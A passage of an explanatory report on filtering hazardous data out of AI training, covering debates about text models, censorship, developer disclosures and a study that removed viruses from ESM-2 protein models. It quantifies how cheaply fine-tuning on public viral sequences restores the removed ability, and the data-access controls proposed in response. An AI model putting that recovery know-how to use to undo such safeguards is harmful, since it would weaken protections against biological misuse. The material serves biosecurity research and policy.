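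O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting the hazardous papers with false information and adding them to the training data, hoping that false information would be harder to undo than missing information. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps by exposing the models to the subject's vocabulary.

### Can a filter be precise enough?

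A filter that removes only explicit weapons material may do little to reduce a model's dangerous capabilities if the model can still learn the underlying science, while a broader filter would make the model much less useful to doctors and biologists. Lee and colleagues measured the overlap between hazardous and ordinary biology by comparing one model's internal representations of different questions. On a two-dimensional map of those representations, 43 per cent of ordinary virology questions fell in the region that held 90 per cent of the WMDP biology questions. The real overlap could be smaller, since questions that look close on the map may be far apart in the full representations, which have thousands of dimensions.

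Anthropic is sceptical of filtering pretraining data as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. It found that narrow filtering had relatively small effects, and expected that an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. It prefers classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic gave no figures with this explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether the effects were small because weapons knowledge is inseparable from ordinary science or because the filters were not good enough.

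O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard better classifiers as "a tractable engineering problem". Filtering with their fairly crude word list reduced accuracy on one version of the WMDP test to chance, with little harm to general knowledge. This is good evidence that a filter can separate the knowledge tested by two sets of exam questions, but weaker evidence about research skills, which neither WMDP nor MMLU measures. They also used WMDP to define the target, and acknowledge that they avoided the harder question of what should count as dangerous knowledge.

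Rathi and Radford accept that dual-use knowledge is hard to filter well, but they consider filtering the safer option while safeguards added later remain easy to remove. They suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users, and cite earlier proposals by Greenblatt and Shlegeris and by Wybitul for restricting access. The developer could make the full model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, instead of training both from scratch.

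Much of the disagreement about filtering arises because people have different models in mind. A company that runs its own model can screen every request, so leaving dangerous knowledge in the model is less risky. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can no longer screen requests, and the main remaining protection is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge.

### Censorship

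Filters can remove any subject, including ones that a government dislikes. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that safety researchers are refining methods that work equally well for censorship. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove politically "problematic" text from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, much like the word list for biology. Western models also avoid some topics when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because censorship has already shaped the available text.

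Filtering is attractive for safety because its effects are hard to undo, but this also makes it more harmful when used for censorship. A user can sometimes persuade a model to answer a question it first refused, but cannot get it to recall an event that was absent from its training data.

Ball and Hackemann partly answer the censorship concern themselves. Of the methods they compare, filtering is the hardest to misuse, because it requires control of the training pipeline and a new model trained from scratch. A censor can get quicker results by fine-tuning a finished model or giving it hidden instructions. They do not want safety research to stop, and recommend competition between models, better audits and public education. Anyone with an open-weight model can also easily restore a missing piece of history, which limits the harm. Audits are harder for hazardous subjects than for political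 ones, because a full list of what a developer removed would also be a guide to dangerous material.

### What developers report

OpenAI made one of the more specific public statements about filtering in the model card for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), says OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. Its later system card for GPT-6 Astra is vaguer and mentions only a filtering process.

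Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues also list Anthropic among the companies that have mentioned filtering. When they reviewed these statements in 2025, they found that no company had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it had measured the effect. Chen and colleagues' experiment, which Anthropic published in the same month as that review, reports an effect for two test models, but not for any publicly available version of Claude.

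## Filtering experiments in protein and genome models

Some AI models train on biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. They write DNA the same way, with four letters. ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, trained on tens of millions of protein strings. At each training step, software picked 15 per cent of the amino acids, hid most of them, and adjusted the model to assign a higher probability to the correct ones.

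Related proteins in different species descend from a common ancestor, and mutations that ruin a protein tend to die out. The surviving sequences therefore show which amino acids can occupy each position. A model that has learned these patterns gives a low probability to a damaging mutation, even without labels showing which mutations do damage. Genome models learn similar patterns in DNA.

Counting is simpler in protein and genome data than in text. Each sequence in the public databases has a taxonomic label for the organism it came from, so a researcher can count or remove all the viral proteins without searching for names or judging which passages are relevant.

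The labels still leave gaps. Lists of which viruses infect humans are incomplete, and a protein from another organism can closely resemble a viral one, much as a paragraph can state a fact without naming its subject. Counts also depend on the unit used. The database used for ESM-2 groups proteins that share about half of their sequence, and the model trains on one representative of each group. A count is therefore the number of distinct proteins, not the number of times laboratories have sequenced them.

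### Removing viruses from ESM-2

In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford University and other organisations published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Developers usually release biological models as open weights, and according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have cited filtering to justify this.

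The researchers trained 23 models with the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full data and others on filtered versions. Each filter in the table also removed everything removed by the filters above it.

| Removed from the training data | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
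| Virus families that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters. They then gave the models three tests.

1. **Language modelling.** The model predicts each amino acid in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that were not in its training data. The score is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model finds the correct amino acids less probable.
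2. **Mutation effects.** The model ranks mutations by how probable it finds them compared with the original amino acid. The researchers compared its rankings with laboratory measurements from 31 viral assays and 186 non-viral ones.
3. **Contacts.** A simple statistical model uses the protein model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

The table shows how removing all viruses changed the results on viral proteins.

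| Parameters | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Correlation on mutation effects | Precision on contacts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | no material drop |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | no material drop |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A 0.173 increase in cross-entropy means the filtered model gave the correct amino acid about 16 per cent less probability on average. The 0.124 drop in correlation is large for these models, because even the unfiltered ones aren't very good at predicting viral mutations. On 18 of the viral assays, the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had a mean correlation of about 0.26, and the model with the widest filter had 0.14.

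Results on non-viral proteins hardly changed. Cross-entropy stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and filtering slightly improved contact prediction in the two largest models. Filtering separated viral from non-viral proteins more cleanly than it separated medicine from biology in the text experiments, probably because the labels are very accurate and viruses make up less than one per cent of the data.

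### Why larger models lost more

The loss from filtering grew with model size because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much, for the models trained without viruses. On non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 for both. The smallest unfiltered models had learned so little about viruses that filtering removed hardly anything, as expected from the curves for facts.

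The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain, and the 36 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 60. But the same trend appeared on all three tests. The loss in language modelling was also still growing when training stopped, at less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2, so longer training would probably have increased it.

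The filtered models' progress on viral mutations must have come from proteins that the filter left in. Some of that progress seems to reflect general knowledge about how proteins work. In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of a mutation's effect on fitness (how well the protein or virus functions) more than predictions of its effect on stability (whether the protein holds its shape). Stability depends on physical rules that apply to all proteins, so a model can learn more about it from bacterial or mammalian proteins. The comparison is rough, since only six of the viral assays measured stability and the two sets of assays may differ in difficulty.

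Larger models also learned more from proteins that resemble viral ones. Removing these as well as the viruses made no significant further difference to the smallest model, but it raised the largest model's cross-entropy on viral proteins by another 0.086, half as much again as removing the viruses alone. A filter that removes only proteins labelled as viral may therefore be enough for a small model but leave a larger one with proteins that teach it about viral ones.

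### One family accounts for most of the loss

The losses varied widely between virus families. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 77 per cent of the total loss in language modelling among the families with enough test proteins to compare. On mutation effects, the correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.342 over six assays, and this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. Without those assays, the average drop would have been about 0.07 instead of 0.124. For nine assays on the influenza family, the drop was 0.018.

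Filtering reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models predicted their proteins best. The largest unfiltered model gave the correct amino acid an average probability of about 35 per cent for retroviruses, compared with 19 per cent for the next best family and 5 per cent for guessing. Across 30 groups of viruses, performance tended to drop more for those the unfiltered model predicted better (rank correlation 0.52). The researchers measured prior performance and the drop on separate halves of each group's proteins, so random error in one measurement couldn't produce this correlation by itself.

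For safety purposes, the loss fell partly on the wrong proteins. At 650 million parameters, about 82 per cent of it came from proteins of human-infecting virus families that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. Proteins from the listed pathogens, including influenza A, contributed less than 6 per cent. The filter didn't necessarily fail on these, because the unfiltered model may have performed poorly on them to begin with, but the average overstates the filter's effect on most of the listed viruses.

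### What this suggests about frequency

The number of sequences in a family is a poor guide to how well a model learns it. Retroviruses made up about 3 per cent of the viral sequences that the filter removed, yet they accounted for most of the loss. Perhaps their proteins are more alike, so the model learns more about the others from each one. In that case, a useful count would have to allow for how similar the examples are. The same problem arises when counting documents that state the same fact in different contexts.

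Two other results support the frequency premise. When the researchers removed only some virus families from a 650-million-parameter model's data, performance fell mainly on those families and hardly changed on the rest, so the models needed examples of a family to predict it well. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that protein language models predict proteins from larger families better. The same was true of the latest Claude models, even for families that no scientific paper had discussed, so Claude must have learned from the sequences themselves. This pattern is only a correlation, and larger families may be easier to predict for other reasons.

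Each filter in the ESM-2 study kept or removed whole families of sequences, so the results cannot show how steeply performance changes with frequency or whether there is a threshold frequency. Keeping a tenth or a hundredth of a family's sequences would have measured the effect of frequency much more directly. Wider filters had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but caused only about 1.6 times the loss on viral proteins. But the additional sequences came from different organisms, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of changing the number of examples of one thing.

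The tests also measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm, and the researchers say that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, and it does not look up related sequences when it makes a prediction. Models that look them up might be less affected by filtering, because filtered language models could similarly use facts supplied in the prompt.

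### Restoring the lost performance

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the viral sequences that the filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the approximate computing cost, at $4 per GPU-hour.

| Parameters | Language modelling | Mutation effects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 or 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
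| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The recovery that used the most data needed no more than 0.4 per cent as much as the original training, and it was nearly complete. When the researchers gave the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models the same extra training on laboratory measurements, their correlations on viral mutations differed by no more than 0.001. Performance recovered less than average on a few assays and fell slightly on non-viral proteins.

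The filtered model also regained some ability from data that contained no viruses. Training it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral mutations and 33 per cent on a separate set of viral assays. The gain partly reflects better use of general knowledge, because the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead of the filtered one.

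The cost is similar to that of partly restoring the text models of O'Brien and colleagues, who saw good data as the real obstacle. Such data is much easier to find for proteins because the removed sequences are public, and the labels that make a filter accurate also make it easy to find what it removed. The researchers therefore left the cost of data out of their estimate, though they say this may not be reasonable for other kinds of model.

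The results conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that larger models need proportionally less further training to recover. The larger protein models needed proportionally more. They improved more with each training step, but not enough to make up for having lost more.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the experiments were designed. All the protein models trained on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more. The reported costs imply that the protein model with 150 million parameters recovered after about 0.3 billion tokens (here, amino acids), and the one with 3 billion after 0.8 to 1.3 billion. The larger model had 20 times as many parameters but needed at most about five times as many tokens. If its original training data had also grown 20-fold, the proportion needed for recovery might well have fallen, as it did for Rathi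 and Radford. But with longer training, filtering would also have removed more of the larger model's ability, so only a new experiment could show whether the proportion would fall.

Even if both results are true, filtering may not be a strong protection. If the cost of restoring a protein model kept rising roughly in proportion to its parameter count, restoring one with 75 billion parameters would still cost only about $2,000.

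### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Developers have excluded viral data from the training of two well-known biological models as a safeguard. ESM3-open, which generates proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes.

Both exclusions seem to have worked as intended. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting fitness from the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The evidence for ESM3-open is stronger because its developers could compare models trained with and without the viral data. Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2, so some of its weakness might have existed without the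 filtering. ESM-2, for example, was not particularly good at viral proteins even though it was trained on them.

Black and colleagues (2025) tested how durable Evo 2's data exclusion was by fine-tuning the model on sequences from human-infecting viruses. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the model got better at predicting human viral sequences it had not trained on. It also improved on a task about variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Black and colleagues had no unfiltered version for comparison, so they could show that the model had gained some ability, but not whether it had regained everything the filter took away. The ESM-2 study answers that question for a different, smaller model.

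*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also concludes that filtering is not enough on its own, because fine-tuning can sometimes restore the excluded knowledge quickly.

### Restricting access to the data

If restoring a capability costs less than $100 once someone has the data, controlling the data may make more sense. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for information about pathogens. The levels would apply only to newly created data.

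| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity checks |
| 3 | Dangerous traits of viruses that infect humans | Approval of each use |
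| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own code. The data stays inside, and staff check any results before they leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records. An independent board would set the rules, and scientists could appeal its decisions. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, but data about a serious ongoing outbreak would be exempt.

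The case for such controls is that data is harder to obtain than computing power. Measuring the effects of thousands of viral variants requires laboratories, money and expertise, while anyone can rent a chip. Biological models are also likely to keep needing large datasets, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers could release models more freely if access to the data needed to undo their filtering were restricted.

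The proposal assumes that a model can acquire a capability only from closely related data. The ESM-2 study supports this, because removing one virus family had little effect on predictions about others. (Two of its authors, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the proposal.) But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. They say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of ordinary sequence data.

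The most obvious weakness of the controls is that they come too late for existing data. They would not have prevented the recovery of the ESM-2 models, which used sequences that were already public in 2021. Trying to withdraw those sequences now would inconvenience legitimate scientists more than anyone who had kept a copy. Controls make more sense for detailed laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet, though they would then slow future progress in dangerous capabilities rather than remove present ones.

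The controls would also be expensive. Trusted research environments would need enough secure computing to train AI models, and existing ones have not been used for training at that scale. Small laboratories would probably need public funding to take part. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves note that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer a request, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. They propose guaranteed deadlines, but meeting them would require enough qualified reviewers. Every country with significant biological laboratories would also have to adopt similar rules, or the data could be published elsewhere.

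Other critics object to the emphasis on risk. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, call it reactive and want governments to invest in the benefits of biological AI as well. Managed access need not reduce sharing. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, says that American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems and proposes managed access partly as a remedy. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the researchers who proposed the data-level framework want most biological data to remain open.

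One of those authors, Jassi Pannu, told Axios in February 2026 that the concern was models built for biology, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. That distinction has since become less clear. By November, Tu had found that Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied bacterial proteins better than any open protein language model in the comparison. The test did not cover viruses, and predicting amino acids is far from designing a pathogen. But if general-purpose models also learn from sequence databases, rules on access to data would have to apply to their developers too.
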